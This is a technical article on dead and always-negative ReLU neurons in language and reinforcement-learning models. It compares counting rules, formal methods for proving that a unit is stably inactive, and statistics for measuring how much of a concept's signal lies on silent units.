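On a single token, the first and last layers have similar numbers of silent units. Over a batch, nearly all of the last layer's units fire at least once, while the number of silent units in the first layer barely changes after the first sequence. Plotting the number of silent units against the amount of data is therefore a useful check. If the curve is still falling at the end, the count is too high.

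The number of live units also varies between training runs, in addition to any sampling error. Norton trained the same Breakout agent three times from the same encoder, and the number of live units out of 64 differed by up to 7. A difference of that size between two networks may be due to chance in training, even if both counts are exact.

### Dead neurons in two generations of language models

Voita and colleagues made one of the first large counts of dead neurons, which they defined as neurons that never fired across a dataset of more than 20 million tokens. They studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. The text came from sources including encyclopedia articles, online discussions, computer code, mathematics problems, court opinions and medical abstracts. Larger models had more dead neurons, and in some layers of the largest model,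 more than 70 percent of the neurons were dead. These layers were all in the first half of the network, and the second half had essentially no dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues give two possible explanations. The neurons may be unable to fire on any text, or each may respond to a pattern too rare to have come up. The second is plausible because the same layers contain many live neurons with very narrow triggers. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. If a neuron like this responded to a word that appears once in 20 million tokens, it would have a 37 percent chance of never firing on a random sample of that size.

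Running more random text through the model is an inefficient way to decide between the two readings. For neurons that respond to single tokens, an analyst could instead run every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that are rare in ordinary text. Longer patterns have too many combinations to try, so only a proof that covers the whole input domain could show that the neuron never fires.

A more recent measurement bears on the rare-pattern reading, although it defines "dead" differently. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, examined Rnj-1, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, on four datasets (two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics). On each dataset, between 5,626 and 5,633 of the model's 524,288 neurons were dead by their criteria, or about 1.1 percent, concentrated in the early layers. At least 99.8 percent of the neurons that were dead on one dataset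 were also dead on the other three. Neurons that specialised in code or mathematics would have been active on one dataset and dead on the others, so the overlap is evidence against specialisation by subject. The neurons could still respond to patterns that are rare in all four datasets.

The figures count dead neurons rather than always-negative ones. A neuron counts as dead if its root-mean-square activation is below 5 percent of the layer's median and its leverage is below 1 percent of the layer's average in both of its weight matrices. These criteria do not depend on the sign of the pre-activation. Rnj-1's gates also use GELU instead of ReLU, so a neuron could be useful to the next layer without ever being positive. For example, a gate that always sat at −0.75 would pass on about −0.17 every time.

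Leverage measures a neuron's share in the updates made by Muon, the optimiser that trained Rnj-1. If G is the running average of the gradients, with one row per neuron, and its singular value decomposition is G = UΣVᵀ, then neuron i's leverage is the squared length of row i of U. To compute it, Dewulf and colleagues accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps while keeping the model's weights fixed. They chose both cut-offs because these had picked out the dead neurons in their own smaller models, and they describe the survey of published models as preliminary.

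In Laguna-XS.2, a newer model in which only the first layer is an ordinary dense layer, about 28.5 percent of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dead by the same criteria, and again they were almost the same neurons on every dataset. So the early layers have the most inactive neurons in both generations of models. The 70 percent in OPT and the 1.1 percent in Rnj-1 can't be used to judge whether newer models waste fewer neurons, because the first figure is for the worst layers under a strict rule and the second is for a whole model under a looser one.

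### Other counting rules

Many studies count a neuron as dead even if it fires occasionally or weakly. Norton uses two such rules: under the 0.01 rule, a neuron is alive if its average output is above 0.01, and under the 1 percent rule, it is alive if its pre-activation is positive on at least 1 percent of the examples.

The dormancy score compares a unit's average output with that of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for unit i in a layer of H units as

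sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)

where hᵢ is the unit's output and E is the average over the data. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Sokar and colleagues describe the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but with this formula they average 1 and sum to H. They use τ = 0 to track dormant units during training, and 0.1 in most of their experiments on resetting them. At τ = 0 the dormant units in a ReLU layer are exactly those that never fired on the sample. At higher values the rule also includes units that do fire, and Sokar and colleagues acknowledge that these could affect what the network computes.

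The rules' results differ most for units that fire rarely but strongly, or often but weakly. Suppose the average output across a layer is 0.5, and the layer contains unit A and two others, C and D.

| | Unit A | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on | no examples | 0.1% | 50% |
| Output when it fires | – | 20 | 0.01 |
| Average output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Strict negativity | dead | alive | alive |
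| 0.01 rule | dead | alive | dead |
| 1 percent rule | dead | dead | alive |
| Dormancy, τ = 0.025 | dormant | alive | dormant |
| Dormancy, τ = 0.1 | dormant | dormant | dormant |

Unit C could detect a rare word, and it may be the most active unit in the layer when it fires. The 1 percent rule and the higher dormancy threshold both classify it the same way as unit A.

Unit D shows that rules based on the size of the output depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes exactly the same function, but the unit's average output is now 0.5 and it counts as alive under every rule in the table. Strict negativity and the 1 percent rule don't depend on scale, because rescaling leaves the sign of z unchanged.

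The dormancy score also depends on the other units in the layer. If only three of 64 units are alive, their scores average about 21, because the 61 dead units pull down the layer's average output. A weak unit therefore exceeds the threshold much more easily in this layer than in one with few dead units.

Requiring a unit to be negative on every example matches the definition of always-negative, but a single tiny positive value then excludes the unit. A layer can therefore have no always-negative units and still contain many that almost never fire. For a study of what the ReLU erases, the best approach is to use this strict rule and report the firing rates of the units that narrowly miss it.

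The choice of rule can reverse a result, though sometimes it makes no difference. Norton's two rules gave the same number of live units in 48 of 54 Breakout runs. But after Norton subtracted the average screen in Pong, 59 to 63 of the 64 units were alive under the 1 percent rule and only 38 to 53 under the 0.01 rule. Subtraction makes a layer's inputs smaller, which may have pushed the average output of some regularly firing units below the fixed cut-off of 0.01. Norton also used 15 rules to test whether the layer after the encoder loses more of its units than the next layer. It did under 12 of them, but the result reversed when a unit needed an average output above 0.3 or 1.0 to count as alive.

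None of these cut-offs carries over directly to other activation functions. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a different output criterion for each family: near zero for ReLU, near −1 or 1 for tanh, and small compared with the rest of the batch for functions such as Leaky ReLU, which scales down negative values.

### Scores based on gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that the question for a network still in training is whether a unit can learn, and that its output is a poor guide to this. Their score has the same form as the dormancy score but uses the size of the gradient:

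Gᵢ = E|∂L/∂hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|∂L/∂hₖ|)

where L is the loss. They prove that in a plain ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of zero also has a gradient score of zero.

The formula does not quite match the proof because it uses the gradient at the unit's output, which can be large for a dead unit. If the next layer multiplies unit A's output by a non-zero weight u, a change in that output would change the loss, even though the output never changes. The proof includes the next step back, which multiplies this gradient by the ReLU's slope, and that slope is zero for a dead unit. To reproduce the theorem, a program must measure the gradient at z or at the incoming weights. If the network rescales its weighted sums jointly before the ReLU, only the gradient at the ReLU's input is certain to be zero for a dead unit.

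A unit can have a gradient score of zero without always being negative. If all its outgoing weights are zero, it gets no gradient even if it fires on every example, because its output doesn't affect the loss. The score also gives little information about units with unusual firing patterns. A detector that rarely fires, like unit C, gets gradients only on the few examples where it fires, so its average score can be low.

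Liu and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from agents that control simulated robots. In one agent with residual connections and normalisation, removing the units that the gradient score marked as inactive hurt performance less than removing those that the dormancy score marked. They attribute the dormancy score's failures in such networks to branches that merge before the activation function, activation functions that pass negative values, and normalisation, which changes the size of a unit's output. This supports using gradient scores to decide which units to reset in such networks, but the sign of z is a direct test for always-negative units in a ReLU layer.

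### Silencing the units counted as dead

If a rule for counting units as dead allows some firing, the units below its cut-off might still matter. Norton tests this by setting the outputs of chosen units to zero in a trained agent and letting it play again. Zeroing the units counted as alive should lower the score to a level that Norton fixed in advance, and zeroing the units counted as dead should leave it about the same.

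In Norton's agents, the later layers receive input only through the layer under test. If the units counted as dead output zero on every screen, silencing the others gives the later layers the same input on every screen, so the agent can't respond to what is on it. The check can fail if the supposedly dead units pass on enough information to play with, if they output zero on the screens used for counting but fire on screens that come up during play, or if an agent that can't see the screen happens to score above the chosen level.

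The agents passed the check in the first Breakout experiments and barely passed it in Space Invaders. They failed it at one offset level in a follow-up Breakout experiment, in an older experiment with a trained encoder, and in an experiment that varied the width of the layer. Norton did not run the check on the Pong agents, so the counts for those agents show only how often the units fired.

### How far below zero

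A list of silent units treats a unit that just missed firing the same as one that never came close. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, separate these cases in sparse autoencoders. They gave language models short prompts such as "This is a shovel" and then added an adjective, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Between 20 and 60 percent of the autoencoder units that had fired on the noun typically stopped firing on it once the prompt contained adjectives. Bolik and colleagues then looked at the pre-activations of the lost units and sorted them into two groups:

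near zero: −θ ≤ z ≤ θ

clearly negative: z < −θ

Many of the autoencoders use JumpReLU, which outputs zero until z exceeds a learned threshold. For these, θ is that threshold, and for the rest it is 0.1. In the language model Gemma 3 270M, the analysis covered lost units that had still been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, about 80 percent of these units were near zero and only a few were clearly negative. Adding the adjective had mostly removed what made these units fire, without pushing z far below zero.

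These units fire on other prompts, but the same distinction applies to units that are always negative. A fixed cut-off is less suitable for those. Bolik and colleagues chose 0.1 from a geometric argument about the angle between the unit's weights and its input, and note that they left out a scale factor that comes from the size of the input. Dividing the distance between a unit's largest pre-activation and zero by the standard deviation of its pre-activations gives a margin that doesn't depend on scale. For example, suppose two units never fire on the dataset and both have a largest pre-activation of −0.1. A unit with a standard deviation of 1 has a margin of 0.1, so a slightly unusual example could make it fire, while a unit with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a margin of 2.

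If a unit's pre-activation is normally distributed, its margin can be converted into an expected number of firings. The largest of 8,192 values typically lies about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a margin of 0.1, zero is then 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the unit would fire about 960 times in 20 million tokens. With a margin of 2, zero is 5.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number falls to 0.07. The 3/n limit is the same for both units because it takes into account only that neither fired.

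The calculation fails for units with rare, strong triggers. For example, a neuron might stay at about −2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but jump to 5 on one particular word. In a sample of 8,192 tokens without that word, its maximum would be about −1.24 and its margin about 6, larger than that of either unit above, yet it would fire the first time the word appeared. Large margins are therefore reassuring only where z varies smoothly, and the token detectors in OPT show that this can be a poor assumption in the early layers of language models.

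Many models run in number formats that keep only two or three significant digits, so rounding can flip the sign of a pre-activation close to zero. Before adding a unit with a small margin to the final list, the analyst should recompute its largest pre-activations at higher precision and test it on more data.

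## Proving that a neuron is negative for every permitted input

Testing a silent unit on more data lowers the upper limit on its firing rate, but never to zero. Such testing is enough for studying what a ReLU erases on a given set of photographs, but not for safely deleting the unit from a network whose mistakes are dangerous. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) worked with 45 networks designed to keep drones from colliding. Drones have little memory, so smaller networks are useful, but deleting a unit that would fire in an untested situation could change the network's advice.

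To guarantee that the unit never fires, an analyst must prove that it is stably inactive on a domain, a set containing every input the network may receive. The domain must have limits, because a first-layer unit with any non-zero weight becomes positive for some sufficiently extreme input. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, the domain is usually every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a program rescales the pixels before the first layer, the analyst must rescale the limits in the same way.

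### Interval bounds

The simplest proof needs only the smallest and largest value of each input. If input k lies between l_k and u_k and has weight w_k, then

upper bound on z = bias + Σₖ max(w_k l_k, w_k u_k)

A positive weight adds most to z when its input is at its maximum, and a negative weight does so when its input is at its minimum. Replacing max with min gives the lower bound.

For example, a neuron might compute z = 2a − 3b − 4 before the ReLU, where the inputs a and b are between 0 and 1. Its upper bound is 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, at a = 1 and b = 0, and its lower bound is 0 − 3 − 4 = −7, at a = 0 and b = 1. Since z never exceeds −2, the neuron is stably inactive.

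For deeper layers, the calculation passes each unit's range through the ReLU and uses the result as an input range for the next layer. The range from −7 to −2 becomes 0. The formula printed in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* omits this step, so a program that followed it literally could produce false proofs. For example, if the next unit adds this 0 to a bias of 1, its pre-activation is always 1, but the formula gives an upper bound of −2 + 1 = −1.

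In the first layer, the interval bound is exact if the inputs can vary independently. In later layers it can be too high, because the extreme values it combines may not all occur for the same network input. Suppose z = 2a − 2b − 0.5, and a and b always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. The interval bound uses a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 1.5. But the first two terms always cancel, so z is −0.5 for every input and the unit is stably inactive, which the interval method fails to show.

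All the units in a layer depend on the same input, so their values restrict one another. Interval bounds ignore these restrictions. The resulting error builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds can widen exponentially with depth.

### Tighter bounds and splitting

Suppose two units, with outputs a and b, both have pre-activation x, where x is between −1 and 1. These units are unstable. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines an unstable unit as one whose bounds establish neither that it always fires nor that it never fires.

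A better method keeps x in the formula so that it can cancel. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual version, which encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the graph's two end points, and the lower line passes through zero with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. Here the upper line gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, and a lower line with slope 0.5 gives b ≥ x/2. Therefore

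z = 2a − 2b − 0.5 ≤ (x + 1) − x − 0.5 = 0.5

This bound is tighter than 1.5 but still above zero. Splitting the range of x completes the proof. Both outputs equal x when x is at least 0, and both are 0 when x is at most 0, so z is −0.5 in either case.

In branch and bound, a program splits either the range of inputs or the cases in which an unstable unit is on or off, then computes new bounds for each part (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). With enough splits it can settle any unit in a ReLU network, but the number of parts may double with each unstable unit. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the worst case as growing at least as fast as 2ᵁ for U unstable units, so settling ten of them in advance cuts the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

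### The exact method

Mixed-integer linear programming finds the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. To use it here, an analyst gives every ReLU in the earlier layers a variable s that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. With h for the unit's output and r for how far its pre-activation lies below zero, the constraints are:

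z = h − r

0 ≤ h ≤ M s

0 ≤ r ≤ M′ (1 − s)

s is 0 or 1

The constants M and M′ are upper bounds on h and r, and interval bounds can provide them. If s = 1, the third line forces r to 0, so h = z and z cannot be negative. If s = 0, the second line forces h to 0, so z = −r and z cannot be positive. In both cases h = max(0, z), which is the ReLU's output.

The solver also receives the weighted sums that connect the layers and the limits on the network's inputs. It then maximises the pre-activation of the unit being tested, ignoring all later layers. If the maximum is at or below zero, the unit is stably inactive. In the example, z is −0.5 whether both units are on, both are off, or x is exactly 0.

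Solvers usually begin by letting each s take fractional values. In the example, this gives an upper bound of 0.5 when M = M′ = 1, the same bound as the two lines give. When M = M′ = 10, it gives 9.5, so loose interval bounds can make the exact method much slower. The solver then tries whole values of s until it finds either an upper bound below zero, which proves that the unit is inactive, or an input that makes z positive, which disproves it. It can therefore stop before finding the exact maximum.

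### What Serra and co-authors found

In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) applied this method to MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers. They trained 31 networks for each setting and varied the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss.

| Units per layer | ℓ1 strength | Accuracy | Stably inactive units removed | Run time |
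|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0 of 50 | 28 s |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 4.2 of 50 | 29 s |
| 50 | 0 | 97.62% | 0 of 100 | 112 s |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 15.1 of 100 | 106 s |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0 of 200 | 385 s |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 of 200 | 456 s |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 of 200 | 421 s |

Without the penalty, no units could be removed. A mild penalty improved accuracy and made about 8 to 15 percent of the units provably inactive. A stronger one roughly doubled the number at width 100 but lowered accuracy by a percentage point. The penalty can make a unit's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias. If the bias is negative, no permitted input can then raise the pre-activation above zero.

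Solving a separate problem for every unit is wasteful, because the problems share almost all their constraints. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced them with one. Their method exploits the fact that a single input is enough to show that a unit can fire:

1. Run the training images through the network and cross off every unit that fires.
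2. Ask the solver for a permitted input that activates as many of the remaining units as possible, and cross those off too.
3. Repeat until the solver proves that no permitted input activates any remaining unit. All of those units are then stably inactive.

The same search also identifies units that are always on. The solver does all this in one run, and the units it eliminates no longer count towards its objective.

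The new method's median speed-up over the 2020 method was 83 times on MNIST. On two collections of small colour photographs, it was 183 times (CIFAR-10) and 137 times (CIFAR-100). The median speed-up on MNIST grew with network size, from 77 times with two layers of 100 units to 193 times with two layers of 400. The new method took 3 to 4 seconds on a network with two layers of 100.

Depth still slowed the method. In the reported settings, runs on networks with two layers of 800 units took between 38 and 1,300 seconds on average. On networks with five layers of 100 units, less than a third as many in total, three of the five runs in one setting reached the three-hour limit, and the other two averaged about 4,000 seconds. In sufficiently large MNIST networks that were trained with the penalty and were as accurate as those trained without it, the method could remove about 20 percent of the units.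 This figure can include always-on units that the method merged into others.

### What current tools can handle

Any tool that proves limits on a network's output can test a hidden unit if the analyst treats that unit's pre-activation as the output. The strongest tools have become much better since 2021, but the sizes in their benchmarks should be interpreted carefully.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmark networks with up to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds on graphics processors, and uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) shows that speed still varied widely between tools. On one series of queries about networks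 for computer systems, the fastest tool needed about 3 to 6 seconds per proof, while three others needed 10 to 117 seconds.

Many of the competition's image queries cover only a small neighbourhood of one picture, for example by letting each pixel change by up to 1/255. Proving that a unit is negative there is much easier than proving it for every possible picture. Consider a first-layer unit with 784 weights, half of them 0.05 and half −0.05. Its pre-activation spans 39.2 over the whole domain, but within 1/255 of a given picture it can rise by only about 0.15. If it is −3 on that picture, one interval calculation proves that it stays negative throughout the neighbourhood.

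Proofs over a whole domain are practical only for much smaller networks. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, from September 2026, reports that even leading mixed-integer solvers are limited to relatively small networks with no more than a few hidden layers. Networks with few inputs are easier, because a tool can divide the input range itself into small pieces. Some of the competition's two-input networks have tens of millions of parameters.

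The dead neurons that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT are therefore mostly out of reach of the exact method. A cheap bound is available where layer normalisation comes directly before the ReLU layer, because it limits the length of the layer's input to √d, where d is the number of values, before applying a learned scale and shift. Whatever the text, z can then be at most

(bias + contribution of the shift) + √d × (length of the scaled weight vector)

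If d is 4,096 and the scaled weight vector has length 1, the first part must be −64 or lower to prove that the unit is silent. This test is quick enough to run on every unit, but it will miss many units that never fire because it ignores everything else about the text.

### Why silence on the data is often unprovable

The MNIST domain contains every arrangement of 784 grey values, and almost none of them look like digits. Suppose the unit with weights of 0.05 and −0.05 has a bias of −3. On a picture with 100 white pixels placed at random on black, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it would have to be six standard deviations above its mean for the unit to fire. The unit could easily output zero on millions of such pictures. But a picture that is white exactly where the weights are positive gives z = 392 × 0.05 − 3 = 16.6. Although this picture looks like noise, it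 belongs to the domain, so the unit is not stably inactive.

Narrowing the set of permitted inputs can help, but natural images are hard to describe with constraints that a solver can use. In their 2021 experiments, Serra and colleagues required the sum of all pixel values to lie between 15 and 320, the range they observed in MNIST. Uniform random noise has a sum of about 392, with a standard deviation of about 8, so this rule excludes nearly all of it. Among runs that finished both with and without the rule, it reduced the typical run time by 17.7 percent. The rule would not make it possible to prove that the example unit is always negative, because 320 white pixels on positive weights still give z = 13.

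They also tested how well the training images alone predict which units keep the same state. On average, 32 percent of the units in the MNIST networks and 42 percent in the CIFAR-100 networks were always on or always off across the training images. Only about 1 percent of these units changed state on the test images. So a unit's state on the training images can predict its state on similar images well, even without a proof for the full domain.

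Gokulanathan and colleagues tested their aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, on random samples rather than natural examples. After 20,000 samples per network, 1,069 of the 13,500 hidden units had never fired. The verifier proved 535 of these inactive, found inputs that activated 15, and reached its four-hour limit on the other 519. Sampling was therefore right for 97 percent of the units the verifier could decide, but almost half of the 1,069 remained undecided.

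### What each result allows

If a proof succeeds, an analyst can delete the unit without retraining, and the network's outputs stay the same throughout the domain. Any concept gap in the unit's pre-activation disappears from its output on every dataset within that domain. The proof holds only for the current weights, so further training requires a new one.

A proof also covers only the exact condition the verifier checks. Gokulanathan and colleagues tested whether a unit's output could reach 0.01, because their verifier could not test for every output above zero. Their proofs therefore do not rule out positive outputs below 0.01, although changing this threshold made little difference to which units they removed.

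If the tool finds an input that activates the unit, the unit is not stably inactive, though it is still always negative on the original dataset. The analyst should check whether that input is realistic. If it is a plausible photograph, the dataset probably missed something relevant, but an input that looks like noise may never occur in use. If the tool finds no such input but runs out of time or cannot bring its upper bound down to zero, the unit's status on the domain is unknown. Whether the unit can activate or its status is unknown, the analyst can report that it never fired on the data, but cannot call its removal exact.

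Another option is to change the network so that a nearly silent unit becomes silent. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* does this for units that fire on at most 10 percent of a sample. If the required change is small enough relative to the unit's observed range, the method lowers the bias until the unit is negative on the whole sample, adjusts the next layer's biases to make up for the average output lost, and then removes the unit. This can make a network much easier to analyse, but the result approximates the original network, so its accuracy needs testing on data.

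## Measuring the concept in the pre-activations

Measuring every unit's concept gap before the ReLU shows whether any always-negative units respond to a concept. A list of these units, from a dataset scan or a proof, does not show this. Combining the gaps over the layer shows how much of the response to the concept lies on units that output zero.

### The gap, the gap vector and the share

For unit i, the concept gap is

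gᵢ = (mean of zᵢ with the concept) − (mean of zᵢ without it)

A layer of H units has H gaps, which form the gap vector g = (g₁, …, g_H). The squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared gaps, and the always-negative share is the part of that sum that comes from always-negative units:

share = (sum of gᵢ² over always-negative units) / (sum of gᵢ² over all units)

Because of the squares, it doesn't matter whether the concept raises or lowers z. Networks can use either direction. For example, Oursland trained a digit classifier whose nodes are negative on images of their own digit, and it reached 94.93 percent accuracy.

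The share is undefined if every gap is zero. It also doesn't reflect how large the gaps are, so the squared length of the vector belongs next to it in any table of results.

### Which parts are standard statistics

Interpretability researchers already use the difference between two group means to select units. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) ranks the units of a sparse autoencoder by the average absolute difference between two classes and trains a probe on the top few. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) selects neurons in a vision-language model with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled within-group standard deviation.

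The gap vector is also well known as a form of concept activation vector, which is a direction in a layer that stands for a concept. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) obtain theirs by fitting each unit's value as a straight-line function of a label that is −1 or 1. Each unit's slope is half its gap, so their vector points in the same direction as g. Multiplying one unit's values by 10 also multiplies its slope by 10, although they describe the solution as invariant under feature scaling.

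Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure such vectors before and after the activation function. They compare the vector for shape among red objects with the vector for shape among blue objects. They prove that, in very wide networks with certain symmetries, the two vectors are at least as closely aligned before a ReLU as after it, provided they point in broadly the same direction to begin with.

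None of these works treats always-negative units separately. The share and the standardised version below both combine ordinary statistics, but no published study seems to have used either combination, so there are no typical values to compare a result with.

One reason may be that common methods discard silent units early. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes each unit by which examples turn it on, and leaves out units that are always off, because their patterns are all zeros. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) removes filters that never activate before it tests the rest. Kong and colleagues observe that many interpretability methods still count a unit as active only when its pre-activation is positive, even in models that pass on negative values.

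### A network with four units

Suppose each photograph has two properties. The concept c is 1 if it shows stripes and 0 if not, and t is 1 if it was taken indoors and 0 if not. A layer of four units receives c and t as inputs:

z₁ = 2c − 3

z₂ = 2t − 1

z₃ = c + t − 1

z₄ = −t − 1

The dataset contains equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph.

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, outdoors | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
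| Plain, indoors | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped, outdoors | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Striped, indoors | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Mean without stripes | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean with stripes | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Gap** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **0** |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Gap ÷ standard deviation | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

Units 1 and 4 are always negative. Unit 1 has the same values as unit A in the earlier example, and unit 4 varies only with the setting. The gap vector is (2, 0, 1, 0), and its squared length is 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. The always-negative units account for 4 of the 5, so their share is 80 percent, all of it from unit 1.

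The silent units' share is 80 percent, though they are only half of the units. If 90 percent of a layer's units were silent and their gaps were typical of the layer, their share would also be about 90 percent.

### Why the share needs standardising

Multiplying unit 1's weights and bias by 10 changes its pre-activations to −30 and −10. The unit still outputs zero on every photograph, so the network's output doesn't change. But the unit's gap is now 20, and the share rises from 80 percent to 400/401, or 99.75 percent.

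Weight decay can cause the same problem in the other direction. If it shrinks unit 1's weights to 37 percent of their original size while the live units' weights stay the same size, the share falls to 35 percent, even though unit 1 still separates striped from plain photographs perfectly.

Dividing each gap by the unit's standard deviation removes this dependence, because rescaling a unit changes both by the same factor:

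standardised share = (sum of (gᵢ/sᵢ)² over always-negative units) / (sum of (gᵢ/sᵢ)² over all units)

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of zᵢ over the whole dataset. In the example, the squares are 4, 0, 2 and 0, so the standardised share is 4/6, or 67 percent, whatever the scale of unit 1.

The standardised gap equals the correlation between a unit's pre-activation and the label, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of examples that have the concept. This divisor is the same for every unit and cancels, so the standardised share is the silent units' part of the sum of squared correlations.

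Cohen's d would not work as the standardised gap here because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. That is zero for unit 1, where all striped photographs give −1 and all plain ones give −3, so the unit's score would be infinite. The overall standard deviation is zero only for a unit whose pre-activation never changes, and the analyst can leave such a unit out because it has no gap.

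Standardising has a different weakness, which is that a unit that varies by 0.001 counts as much as one that varies by 10 if both track the concept equally well. This may be reasonable for silent units, since their scale has no effect on the output, but for live units it hides differences in strength that the next layer may depend on. Reporting results with and without standardising shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

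Duplicate units can distort both versions. Adding a copy of unit 1 would raise the standardised share from 67 to 80 percent, although the copy contains no new information.

### Small samples and correlated concepts

A measured gap is rarely exactly zero, even for a unit that ignores the concept. Squaring turns these random errors into positive numbers that add up over the layer. On average, the squared measured gap is

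(true gap)² + v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, and v₁ and v₀ are the variances of z in the two groups.

*Probing the Probes* trains its probes on 50 examples with each concept and 50 without. With samples of that size, each unit with a variance of 1 adds about 0.04 to the squared length by chance, so a layer of 1,000 such units adds about 40. One unit with a true gap of 2 adds only 4. If 600 of the 1,000 units are silent, their share of the squared length will be near 60 percent even when no unit has a true gap.

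The standard remedy is to subtract v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀ from each squared gap. Another is to split the data in half, measure the gap in each half and multiply the two results instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out. Either method can give a negative estimate for a single unit, which means that its gap is too small to measure.

More data does not help when the concept occurs together with something else. Erogullari and colleagues use a dataset of celebrity faces in which beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. A gap measured for neckties may partly reflect the difference between pictures of men and other pictures.

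Suppose that, in the four-unit network's data, 80 percent of the striped photographs were taken indoors, but only 20 percent of the plain ones. The gaps become 2, 1.2, 1.6 and −0.6, and the share drops from 80 to 52 percent, although the network is the same. Unit 4 responds only to whether a photograph was taken indoors, but it now appears to respond to stripes.

Measuring the gaps separately for indoor and outdoor photographs and averaging the results restores (2, 0, 1, 0), but it requires labeling each photograph as indoor or outdoor. Yang and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two settings' vectors to measure whether they point in different directions. If they do, the average hides that the units respond to stripes differently indoors and outdoors.

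### Unique and shared information

A high share does not mean that the layer would lose the concept without its silent units. In the example, the live units alone determine c exactly:

c = z₃ − z₂/2 + 1/2

A linear probe on units 2 and 3 therefore classifies every photograph correctly. Unit 1 accounts for 80 percent of the squared gap, but its information about stripes is **shared**. It has no **unique information**, meaning information that a probe cannot get from the other units.

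Unit 2 has no gap, but the probe uses it to correct unit 3. Unit 3 gives 0 for both plain indoor photographs and striped outdoor ones, so no threshold on it alone can classify more than 75 percent correctly. Subtracting half of z₂ from unit 3's value removes the effect of the setting. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls such unrelated signals distractors and shows that they can make a classifier's weights diverge from the direction of the concept. An analyst who used the probe's weights instead of the gaps would wrongly conclude that unit 2 responds to stripes.

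Neurons in trained networks can also share information. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) examines a network with 30 hidden neurons that learns to distinguish two kinds of patterns. The neurons split into one group with weights concentrated on a few neighbouring inputs and another with weights that alternate in sign across many inputs. Either group alone keeps the two classes clearly separated.

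To test for unique information in a real layer, an analyst can train three probes on the pre-activations and compare their accuracy.

| Probe trained on | What its accuracy measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| All units | Everything a linear probe can read from the layer | 100% |
| Live units only | What remains without the silent units | 100% |
| Always-negative units only | What the silent units hold, unique or shared | 100% |

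The difference between the first two accuracies estimates how much information only the silent units hold. If the probe on all units scored 90 percent and the probe on live units scored 80 percent, the silent units would add 10 points. The third probe's accuracy doesn't measure this, because it would be just as high if the live units held the same information.

The comparison is only fair under certain conditions.

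Deleting units from a trained probe can make shared information look unique to those units. A probe on all four units might put its whole weight on unit 1. Without unit 1 it could only guess, but a new probe trained on the other three would be perfect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues for retraining after a deletion. In one experiment in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a ReLU network's error rose when only its most important neurons were kept. Refitting the final layer's weights without changing those neurons brought the error back to about its original level.

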